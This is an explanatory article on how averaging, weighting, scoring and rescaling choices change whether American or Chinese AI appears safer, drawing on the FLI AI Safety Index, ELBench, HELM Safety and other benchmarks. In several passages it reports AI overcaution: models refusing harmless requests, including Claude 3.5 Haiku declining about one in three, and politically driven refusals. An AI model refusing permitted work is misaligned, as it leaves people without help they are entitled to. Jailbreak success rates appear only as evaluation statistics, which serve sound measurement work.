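# How averaging, weighting and scoring choices decide which country's AI looks safer

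## What is being compared when one country's AI is called safer

Comparisons of national AI safety, most often between the United States and China, concern which country's AI developers have less risky models or practices. Nobody can measure a country's AI safety directly, so evaluators test models and grade firms one at a time, and someone then has to turn the results into a statement about the country. Several ways of doing this are defensible, and they don't always put the same country ahead.

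Two statements in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) seem to conflict for this reason. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published safety grades for nine leading AI companies in July 2026. American firms took the first four places: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (owned by Google) and Meta. The same key findings describe inadequate safety as "a global problem, not a regional one."

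Three failing grades support the second statement. They went to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The reviewers also graded companies against absolute standards rather than against each other, and no company scored above a C+. American firms can therefore lead the ranking while each region has a firm that fails. The AFP story, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), reported both that an American lab ranked first and that the industry falls short worldwide.

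Neither statement is a score for the United States or China. The institute scores firms and publishes no national figure. A reader who concludes from its table that American AI is safer has chosen a way to turn firm scores into a national comparison, usually without noticing the choice.

### Three objects of comparison

A national AI ecosystem is a country's AI developers and their models. Some indices also include the country's laws and institutions. A model's developer country is the home country of the firm that made it, wherever people run or use it. For example, a model made by a Chinese firm still counts as Chinese when an American company runs it on its own servers.

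Some test results are grouped by the country a prompt is set in, not the country where the model was made. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models with harmful requests set in the circumstances of ten countries. It used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that a model's developer trained it to refuse. The attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time on average with American prompts and more than half the time with prompts set in the United Arab Emirates or South Korea. These results are useful to users in South Korea, but they are not evidence about AI made there.

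Some claims about developer countries compare how their models behave in tests, rather than their companies or laws. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in education, the Chinese-developed models scored between 94.7% and 99.7% on the refusal tasks, and the American ones between 39.5% and 50.4%. On adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model holds up when someone tries to trick it, the American GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%. Even within this one benchmark, which country's models look safer depends on the test.

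Other claims are about how firms manage risk, such as whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release, publishes the results, or has rules for halting a launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results had appeared by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately, and a model without a published result may behave well or badly. Comparing Chinese firms with American ones would also require the same count for American firms over the same years.

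The Future of Life Institute works under a similar constraint because its graders rely mostly on public material. The institute concedes that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and the company says customers therefore decide which safety controls to build in. It thinks the institute's index penalizes this approach, according to the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The dispute is partly over whether a safety grade should describe the conduct of a model's maker or its deployer.

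A third group of claims concerns how governments regulate AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, such as whether a country has binding AI rules or an official channel for reporting incidents. The assessors judged that only around a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting. They worked from public documents and note that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is absent.

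A region can regulate AI well even if its companies are not careful. The Future of Life Institute describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation but ranks Mistral, Europe's top AI company, last among nine companies. The claim that European AI is safer could therefore be true of its regulation but not of Mistral.

In practice, one score often combines company practice, model behavior and regulation. The institute's index mainly covers company practice, but one of its six domains includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks, which measure model behavior. Regulation also affects the ratings. None of the three Chinese firms has published a safety framework, and the institute says their rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership." A national comparison based on these grades therefore combines all three as well.

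Most national claims draw on four kinds of source:

- Company indices, like the one above, grade firms' practices from documents and surveys.
- Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test individual models.
- Operators of risk-monitoring platforms run the same set of tests on many firms' models and update the results as new models appear.
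- Country indices, among them the Global Index on Responsible AI, score states on things like law, research and investment.

The labels on country indices need particular care. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators, with the United States first and China second. One of its eight groups of indicators is called Responsible AI and counts conference submissions on subjects such as fairness, privacy and security. The Stanford team says this does not fully represent the concept and gave the group a lower weight for that reason. Still, a country can raise its Responsible AI score by submitting more papers, with no change in how its models behave, how its firms manage risk or what its government requires.

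### From test result to national claim

An indicator is one measured item, such as a benchmark result or a grade for a published policy. A composite score is a single number that combines several indicators. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), covers composite scores that rank countries. Its steps are to select the indicators, normalize them (convert them to a common scale), weight and aggregate them, and then test how robust the result is.

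AI safety needs an extra layer. A literacy rate describes a country's population from the start, whereas a jailbreak test describes one model from one firm, and the country enters only when someone groups the firms. The full chain therefore has six links: choose the indicators, normalize them, combine them into a score for each firm, choose the firms that stand for the country, decide how much each firm counts, and compare the totals. The middle of the chain fits in one formula:

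S(country) = Σ_f w(f) × [ Σ_i v(i) × x(f,i) ]

The sign Σ means "add up", i runs over the indicators, and f runs over the chosen firms of one country. x(f,i) is firm f's result on indicator i after normalization, for example on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. A weight is the share of the total that one item carries. Indicator i has weight v(i), firm f has weight w(f), and each set of weights adds up to 1. The part in square brackets is the firm's composite score, and S(country) is the weighted average of those scores. Comparing two countries means computing S for each and seeing which is larger.

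If all the weights are equal, the result is the mean, which is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. Equal weighting is still a choice. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* lists it as one popular method among several, alongside expert opinion and statistical techniques that derive weights from the data.

The Future of Life Institute's grades correspond roughly to the bracket. Its reviewers give each company a grade in a domain and may stress whichever indicators they think matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore has a fixed weight of one sixth, but the v(i) within a domain are unstated and can differ between reviewers. The institute sets no w(f), so anyone who wants a national figure has to supply it.

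Suppose one firm's model scores 100 on refusing harmful requests and 20 on resisting jailbreaks, while a second firm's model scores 60 on both. If the two indicators have equal weight, the arithmetic mean gives both firms a composite score of 60. The degree to which a good result on one indicator can offset a bad result on another is called compensation. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of European Commission training slides, describes the arithmetic mean as allowing perfect compensation at a constant rate, so with equal weights a point gained on one indicator always offsets a point lost on the other. Other rules, such as the geometric mean, allow less compensation. For two scores, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, which would give the first firm about 45 and the second 60.

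The World Internet Conference went further and used a rule that, at its top level, hardly lets a country's strengths offset its weaknesses. To reach the highest of five tiers for AI law, a country must meet all six conditions, one of which is that an authority has issued a penalty, prohibition or other decision about a specific AI product. A country that has every statute on the list but no such decision stays out of the top tier, however good its statutes are. The conference also reports each of its 22 indicators separately and declines to combine them into country scores or a ranking.

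A national score adds up results across companies, so a careful company can offset a careless one, just as a model's strong results on refusals can offset its weak results on jailbreaks. Offsetting is harder to justify between companies than within a model. One model's strengths and weaknesses at least reach the same users, but people who use the careless company's model get no protection from its competitor's caution, and someone looking for a model to misuse will pick the weakest one available.

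### Two countries with three firms each

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the last links. Suppose two countries have three firms each, and everyone agrees on the indicators and the composite scores.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Mean | Median | Worst firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 92 | 48 | 10 | 50 | 48 | 10 |
| Country B | 65 | 60 | 10 | 45 | 60 | 10 |

The median is the middle value when the scores are put in order, or halfway between the two middle values if there is an even number of scores. Country A is safer by 5 points on the mean, but country B is safer by 12 on the median. The two countries tie when compared by their worst firms. All three results are correctly calculated from the same six scores.

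Country A leads on the mean because of one company. If that company's score fell from 92 to 76, A's mean would drop to 44.7, just behind B's, while its median would stay the same. If the score of Country B's weakest firm rose from 10 to 20, that firm would outscore A's weakest, but B's median would not change and its mean, at 48.3, would still be below A's original mean. Each summary responds to some firms and is unaffected by changes in others, so the choice of summary should depend on which firms the question is about.

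The formula covers all three summaries if the firm weights w(f) can depend on rank. The mean gives each of the three firms a weight of one third, the median gives all the weight to the middle firm, and the worst-firm rule gives it all to the lowest-ranked firm. Choosing the median over the mean is therefore still a choice about how to weight firms, because it gives the best and worst firms no weight and uses them only to determine which firm is in the middle.

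The institute's statement about the first four places describes the top of the table, where American companies are well represented. Its other statement, that this is "a global problem", describes something close to the last column, where each region has a failing firm and no region stands out.

Published test results can also favor different countries depending on whether averages or worst cases are compared. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of how political information control shows up in language models, includes a jailbreak test on four American and four Chinese models. The test measured the share of initially refused requests that a jailbreak later got through, so lower is better. For requests in Chinese, the paper reports an average of 52.1% for the American models (a plain mean of the four listed models is 55.4%) and 65.9% for the Chinese models. The medians, about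 49% and 70%, also favor the American group. But the worst single result belongs to an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 91.1%, compared with 84.4% for the worst Chinese model, Kimi K2.6.

These figures are weak evidence about danger, because getting a model to discuss a politically sensitive subject is not clearly a safety failure. They do show that real models' results can differ from their country's average. The split appears in only one language. The worst result comes from a Chinese model in both English (DeepSeek, 87.5%) and French (Doubao, 86.6%), and in those languages the mean, the median and the worst model all favor the American group.

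## Which safety tests count, and how much each one counts

The choice of tests can reverse a comparison between two countries, even before anyone averages the scores of each country's firms. In the education benchmark *ELBench*, the American models refuse far less often than most of the Chinese ones, but some of the American models resist jailbreaks much better. *ELBench* publishes enough detail for readers to reweight the scores by hand.

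A team led from East China Normal University tested nine models. Three came from American firms (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese firms (two versions of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro). The other two, InnoSpark-235B and Safe-InnoSpark, are Chinese models specialized for education. Safety is one of the benchmark's four parts. It has 1,000 items in five families:

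- Refusal items are requests that a model should decline.
- Safe-guidance items are harmful requests that a teacher should steer somewhere constructive.
- Benign items look sensitive but deserve a normal answer.
- Teaching-safety items are multiple-choice questions about harm in teaching, and can have several right options.
- Adversarial items are jailbreak-style prompts.

Models from the same country do not all behave alike. Four of the six Chinese models declined more than 90% of the refusal items, while InnoSpark-235B declined 75.4% and Doubao 61.1%. All six declined more than any American model. On the jailbreak prompts, five of the Chinese models did worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude, but Doubao scored 100%, and Google's Gemini scored only 54.2%.

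Averaging the seven general-purpose models by country gives the following picture.

| Family | Items | Four Chinese models | Three American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 250 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| Safe guidance | 250 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Benign answering | 250 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Teaching safety | 150 | 56.6 | 49.7 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 100 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| All items | 1,000 | 87.1 | 75.1 |

The safety score is an average over all 1,000 items, so each family's weight is its share of those items. Refusal counts for 25% of the score and jailbreaks for 10%. With those weights the Chinese group leads by 12 points, 11 of which come from the refusal family. Without that family the two groups are nearly tied, at 86.8 and 85.5.

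The Chinese group still leads when the five families are weighted equally (82.6 to 73.8). For the American group to lead, the jailbreak prompts would need about 57% of the total weight, with the other four families keeping their proportions. Someone worried mainly about determined attackers might defend that weight, but a school choosing a tutor probably would not. The groups are very small, and the team limits its group-level claims to the models it tested.

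### What a refusal rate measures

The refusal family mixes two kinds of request. Universal-harm items cover privacy violations, illegal activity and dangerous instructions, which most countries would want a model to decline. Region-specific items cover state governance, core values, and ethnic and religious content, and their expected answers follow the norms of Chinese education. The Chinese models refused more of both kinds than the American models did, but the gap was 28.9 points larger on the region-specific items (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5).

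*ELBench* treats a high refusal rate on region-specific items as conformity with one jurisdiction's rules, which may or may not be desirable elsewhere. An American developer that never tried to follow those rules loses points on these items. Dropping them would shrink but not eliminate the Chinese lead on refusals.

Political requests show the difference between caution and conformity more clearly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compares how often Chinese models explicitly refuse English-language requests about China and about foreign countries. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of the requests about China and 11.1% of the foreign ones, Kimi K2.6 refused 84.7% and 11.1%, and Qwen3.8 Max refused 70.8% and 12.5%. Doubao refused more of both, at 98.6% and 61.1%. If these refusals served mainly to prevent harm, the country in the request should matter much less than it does.

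A model that refused every request would score 100% on a refusal test but be useless, so some benchmarks also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3 on safety alignment but refused about one in three harmless requests. Across the platform's data, models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 in absolute value). *CSSBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese-specific attacks on small models, criticizes most earlier Chinese safety tests for using plainly worded harmful requests and ignoring over-refusal, which may make them overestimate how safe a model is.

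GLM-5.1's results vary widely with the test. The evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's grades includes AIR-Bench, which scores models by the share of policy-violating requests they refuse. GLM-5.1 had the highest score, 0.94. It had the lowest score of eight models, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal using safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In *ELBench*, however, it answered 98.4% of the harmless questions normally. Despite its many refusals on AIR-Bench, it evidently also answers hazardous virology questions that models ought to refuse, scoring 98.4 on a set of them where lower is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse, at 99.5, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3.

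### Six domains with unequal contents

The Future of Life Institute uses much broader evidence than a single benchmark provides. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4), and Information Sharing (10). The institute gathered public documents and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise.

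Because the six domains count equally, an indicator in a domain with few indicators can count for more than one in a domain with many. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4.2% of a company's final score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators about 1.7%. Reviewers can weight them differently, however, and the institute acknowledges that this discretion makes it harder to keep scoring consistent across reviewers and domains.

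The institute publishes domain results as letter grades. Its scale assigns each letter a number, such as 2.0 for a C, 1.7 for a C- and 0 for an F, so one can compute an average for the five American companies and another for the three Chinese companies.

| Domain | US mean | China mean | Possible US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 1.08 to 2.16 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | -0.19 to 0.49 |
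| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.04 to 1.79 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0.02 to 1.22 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0.80 to 1.77 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 to 1.64 |

The last column is needed because the value assigned to each letter is the lowest score in a band. In the institute's overall scores, for example, xAI's 0.65 earns an F, although the scale gives F the value 0. If the domain letters follow the same rule, a C- could represent any score from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and an F any score up to 0.7. The American mean in Current Harms would then lie between 1.48 and 1.86, and the Chinese mean between 1.37 and 1.67. The apparent American lead of 0.11 may therefore be a small Chinese lead, and nobody can tell from the letters alone.

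The American mean is higher in the other five domains whatever the exact scores were, although its lead in Existential Safety could be as small as 0.02. Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies failed that domain.

When one country leads on every indicator, no set of weights can put the other ahead. The domain means are close to this case, since even the weighting most favorable to China, which puts everything on Current Harms, gives a near-tie. Under more ordinary weightings, the United States leads clearly. It scores 1.62 to China's 0.49 when the six domain means count equally, and 1.70 to 0.65 when domains are weighted by their number of indicators. In *ELBench*, the two groups lead on different families, so changing the weights can change which group comes out ahead.

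### Four benchmark sets inside one near-tie

The domain means hide differences between the indicators within each domain. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are sets of benchmark results, and neither country leads on all four. The means below cover four American and three Chinese companies, leaving out Meta because the institute had no results for its model.

| Benchmark set | What it covers | US mean | China mean |
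|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Jailbreaks, harmful requests, social bias, over-refusal | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| AIR-Bench | Refusal of requests that violate laws or company policies | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics, robustness | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is safer) | Attacks on agents, virology questions, overconfidence, lying, harmful behavior in games | 45.5 | 57.0 |

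American companies do better on HELM Safety and clearly better on the dashboard, Chinese companies do slightly better on AIR-Bench, and the two groups are level on TrustLLM. A news story could therefore report that either country's AI is safer, depending on whether it cited only AIR-Bench or only the dashboard. The AIR-Bench result also depends heavily on GLM-5.1, whose high refusal rate may partly come from refusing harmless requests.

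Most of the American lead on HELM Safety comes from the treatment of one score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias and one of the benchmark's five components. Its published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores, so the zero apparently did not count, perhaps because the test run had failed. Including it would cut Gemini's average to 0.70 and the American mean to 0.875, just ahead of China's 0.863. Leaving it out was reasonable if the zero came from a technical fault.

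The other five indicators in the domain cover protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking, user privacy, military use and the record of serious incidents. According to the institute, documented harms lowered the scores of companies with strong benchmark results. Reviewers cited lawsuits over self-harm and wrongful death involving OpenAI and Google products, and xAI failed the domain after reports that its model had generated sexual images of minors. Counting incidents lets a score reflect actual harm, which benchmarks cannot do. It may also penalize companies whose products have more users, or whose home country has more active courts and journalists.

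### Safety or transparency

Much of the American lead comes from domains where reviewers can grade only what companies disclose. On the Risk Assessment scale, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Reviewers have little reason to give a higher grade to a company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing. The Information Sharing domain measures openness directly. Two of its ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

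There is a good case for rewarding disclosure, because outsiders can check a published evaluation, find its gaps and hold the company to its promises. A private test can reassure only the people who have seen it. The objection is that publication habits differ between countries for reasons unrelated to how careful companies are. Chinese law requires security assessments before deployment and filings with regulators, so a Chinese company may do safety work that never appears in a public report.

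The institute gives its reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation along with the evidence. The briefing explains which rules are binding and which are voluntary, and that penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. It also points out that companies use the method in a nominally voluntary standard for generative AI to carry out their mandatory security assessments, which makes the standard a compliance benchmark in practice. The institute does not claim to know whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. It leaves that judgment to the reviewers.

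Some of the evidence clearly took regulation into account. The watermarking sheet credits all three Chinese companies with labeling AI-generated text because a national standard requires it, and records no text watermark for Anthropic, Meta or xAI. In Risk Assessment, though, all three Chinese companies got an F despite the briefing. Z.ai had answered the survey, so refusing to cooperate does not explain its F.

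That domain's gap of 1.78 points is good evidence that American companies publish more about their risk testing. Whether they also test more carefully depends on how much testing Chinese companies do in private and whether the assessments those companies file with regulators cover dangerous capabilities, neither of which the grades can show.

### Six sets of weights for the same models

Different users have good reasons to weight the same tests differently. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas, including jailbreak resistance, privacy, code security and over-refusal. They took the 15 models that scored best under equal weights and ranked them again under five other sets of weights, each meant for a particular use. For example, the healthcare set gives more weight to factual accuracy, privacy and safety, and the code-assistant set gives more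 weight to code security and resistance to attacks.

Four models came first under the six weighting profiles. GPT-5 mini led in the equal-weights, code-assistant and content-moderation profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 led for healthcare, Gemini 3 Flash for customer chatbots and GPT-4o for research. On average, a model's best and worst ranks were 6.2 places apart. GPT-4o moved the most, from first for research to fourteenth for code assistants, because it had the best privacy score but weak resistance to jailbreaks.

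All four winners are American, so judging countries by their best model gives the same answer under every profile. Twelve of the 15 models are American and three are Chinese. The American mean is higher under five profiles, by margins of less than one point to about 3.5 points, but the Chinese mean is higher under the code-assistant profile, at 77.0 against 76.6.

Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family cause the reversal. Both scored above 99 on jailbreak resistance, higher than any American model in the group, but only 48.4 and 54.1 on privacy. The larger Qwen model ranked fourth for code assistants and the smaller one fifth, but they took the bottom two places for research. The third Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, scored almost the opposite way, with 84.7 on privacy and 51.8 on jailbreaks. These results are also a reason not to read a national pattern into *ELBench*, where most of the Chinese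 models were weak on jailbreaks.

A 0.4-point difference between the average of twelve models and the average of three does not justify calling Chinese AI safer for programmers. It does show that a defensible change of weights can change which country has the higher average, even when the scores are real. All the tests were in English. Several of the proprietary models were smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' flagships, so the figures provide little evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

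To check whether the six hand-picked profiles exaggerate the instability, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ranked the models under each. They compared each ranking with the equally weighted one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.775 across all the models, so strong models mostly stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom. The order within the leading group was much less stable, and eight models came first at least once.

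### The scorer is part of the test

Two benchmarks with the same subject can disagree because they judge answers differently. Most safety benchmarks consist of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is usually another language model with instructions for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two by pairing every set of prompts with every scorer from five well-known benchmarks, for 25 combinations. The harm categories in all five benchmarks come from AI companies' usage policies. They tested 13 open models, including standard releases, versions adapted to fields like medicine and finance, and versions with their refusal behavior removed. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any disagreement between the scorers came from the scoring.

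The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97.4% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between about 12% and 45% as unsafe on the same prompts. Some of those four count an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific, usable detail, but the ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a typical spread of 0.155 against 0.099). But this pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive.

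Rankings changed most in the middle of the table. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination that entered the ranking analysis, and two of the stripped models stayed among the four least safe, while a mid-table finance model moved across nine rank positions. The study does not compare countries, and its models are far from the frontier, but the pattern matters for national comparisons. If all of one country's models rank above another's, that country will probably keep its lead under a different scorer. If the two countries' models alternate in the middle of the table, the choice of scorer may determine which country has the higher average.

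The AI models that score answers also come from companies in particular countries. *ELBench* used Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to judge open-ended answers, and HELM Safety used GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 for most of its tests. *ELBench* chose Qwen3.6 because it agreed best with human experts among five candidates from American and Chinese companies. None of the tested models belonged to the Qwen family, which guards against the judge favoring related models. These checks do not show whether judges from one country are more lenient toward answers that follow that country's norms.

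The effect of the scorer also varies with the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked the models within each category. For fraud and deception, the average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Scorers disagreed most on borderline prompts, such as a question about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, where one scorer penalizes any substantive explanation and another penalizes only step-by-step instructions.

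Models can also score very badly on privacy. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in ten areas for Aymara, whose evaluation software the paper introduces. The average pass rate was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst models, which averaged 86.2% and 52.4%. A hard area need not change how two countries rank if their models take the same test. But if one country's score comes from a test heavy on misinformation and the other's from a test heavy on privacy, equally safe models could score tens of points apart.

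## Putting different tests on one scale and adding them up

Safety tests report results on different scales. HELM Safety scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer, while the Center for AI Safety's dashboard uses a scale of about a hundred points on which lower is safer. Averaging the two makes sense only after someone converts them to a common scale. The conversion enlarges score differences on some tests and shrinks them on others, so it can change how much each test counts even when the stated weights are equal.

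### Four ways to rescale a result

Let x be one model's result on a test, and let the pool be all the models in the comparison. Four methods are common.

| Method | Formula | Small differences | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Become large if the whole pool scores alike | One extreme result squeezes the other models together |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Become large if the pool's spread is small | Stay far from the rest, with no fixed limit |
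| Percentile rank | Share of the other models that score lower, with a tie counting as half | Count as a full step, however small | Lose their distance from the rest |
| Fixed goalposts | (x − floor) / (ceiling − floor), both set in advance | Keep the same size whatever the pool | Stop at 0 or 1 if they pass a goalpost |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their mean. If lower results are safer, the evaluator reverses the scale, for example by using (highest − x) in the min-max formula. In its training slides, the European Commission (2023) separates linear methods, such as min-max scaling and z-scores, from methods such as ranking that change the shape of the distribution, and warns that different methods may produce different rankings.

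With the first three methods, a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Fixed goalposts avoid this. The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' health, education and income, uses goalposts of 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* page. A country with a life expectancy of 72 therefore scores 0.8, whatever the life expectancy in other countries. *Seclens* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models find security flaws, uses fixed caps for the same reason. Its cap on cost is $0.50 per task, so a model that costs $0.10 scores 0.8. Models that cost $0.60 and $6 both score 0, because the score doesn't reflect differences above the cap.

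Putting two tests on a common scale does not make them measure the same thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) did this with seven indicators for ten models, drawing on company reports, independent benchmarks and governance disclosures, and it cautions that the underlying test protocols are still not equivalent. Of its 70 basic entries, 13 are estimates.

### Five benchmarks, six models

The HELM Safety results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on November 3, 2025 are few enough to work through by hand. They cover five American firms and one Chinese firm, DeepSeek, because HELM had not evaluated the models from Z.ai and Alibaba. All six models are now out of date, and the software went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page. The results are useful for showing the arithmetic, but they are weak evidence about either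 country's AI today.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |
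| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |

HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam all consist of attempts to get a model to help with something harmful. BBQ measures social bias, and XSTest measures over-refusal, though it also includes unsafe requests.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) takes the plain mean of the five scores, which already lie between 0 and 1. The American firms average 0.922 and DeepSeek 0.866, a gap of 5.6 points on a 100-point scale. Min-max scaling within the six models gives a very different result.

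| Benchmark | US mean | DeepSeek | Lowest and highest of the six | US mean, scaled | DeepSeek, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.722 | 0.47 | 0.40 and 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.976 | 0.98 | 0.92 and 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| BBQ | 0.958 | 0.97 | 0.93 and 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.982 | 0.96 | 0.96 and 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| XSTest | 0.972 | 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
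| All five | 0.922 | 0.866 | | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Scaling widens the gap to about 26 points, more than four times its raw size, although the models' answers haven't changed. HarmBench accounts for 90% of the raw gap, and without it the American lead would be 0.7 points. After scaling, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest account for 86% of the gap. DeepSeek trails the American mean by 2.2 points on each of these tests, but all six models fall within a range of four points, and scaling gives DeepSeek a zero for coming last or joint last.

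Min-max scaling divides each benchmark by its range, which works like a second set of weights. One raw point on AnthropicRedTeam (range 0.04) counts as much as 14.5 raw points on HarmBench (range 0.58). Weighting the scaled scores equally is the same as weighting the raw scores about 2% for HarmBench, 15% for SimpleSafetyTests, 21% for BBQ and 31% each for AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. Few people would choose those weights deliberately. The OECD handbook notes that weights in such a sum are exchange rates between indicators, though people usually think of them as measures of importance.

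The benchmarks that gain most from scaling are also poor at separating these models. Stanford's AIMS lab, which catalogs the test items, marks three of the benchmarks as saturated, meaning that most models already score near the top. Its entries list 100 items for *SimpleSafetyTests*, 450 for *XSTest* and 995 for *Anthropic Red Team*. If every XSTest answer were marked right or wrong, a score of 0.97 on 450 prompts would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 points. That margin is small on the raw scale but about 40% of the scaled range.

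### Removing one American model

If an evaluator drops xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's raw mean stays at 0.866, but its scaled mean falls from 0.31 to 0.20. Grok-4 had the lowest score on two benchmarks, so removing it raises the bottom of the scale on both.

- On HarmBench, the lowest score rises from Grok's 0.40 to DeepSeek's own 0.47, so DeepSeek falls from 0.12 to 0.
- On SimpleSafetyTests, the lowest score rises from 0.92 to Gemini's 0.97. DeepSeek's 0.98 was three quarters of the way up the old range and is one third of the way up the new one.
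- On BBQ, Llama still has the lowest score and Claude the highest, so DeepSeek stays at 0.67.
- On AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest, DeepSeek already had a zero and keeps it.

SimpleSafetyTests accounts for more than three quarters of DeepSeek's fall. Without Grok, the scale for that benchmark is 0.03 wide, or three of its 100 prompts. The scaled gap between the countries grows from 26 to 42 points. The raw gap also grows, from 5.6 to 7.7 points, because xAI was pulling down the American average, but DeepSeek's raw score doesn't change.

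Z-scores and percentile ranks do not solve the problem. Using the standard deviation of the six models, z-scores put the American firms 0.75 standard deviations ahead of DeepSeek, with 88% of the lead coming from AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. With percentile ranks, the American firms average 0.54 and DeepSeek gets 0.28, which drops to 0.18 if Grok is removed. Ranks also reverse the result on SimpleSafetyTests. DeepSeek's score of 0.98 is slightly above the American mean, which Grok's low score pulls down, but three of the five American models score higher than DeepSeek, so the American firms lead by rank.

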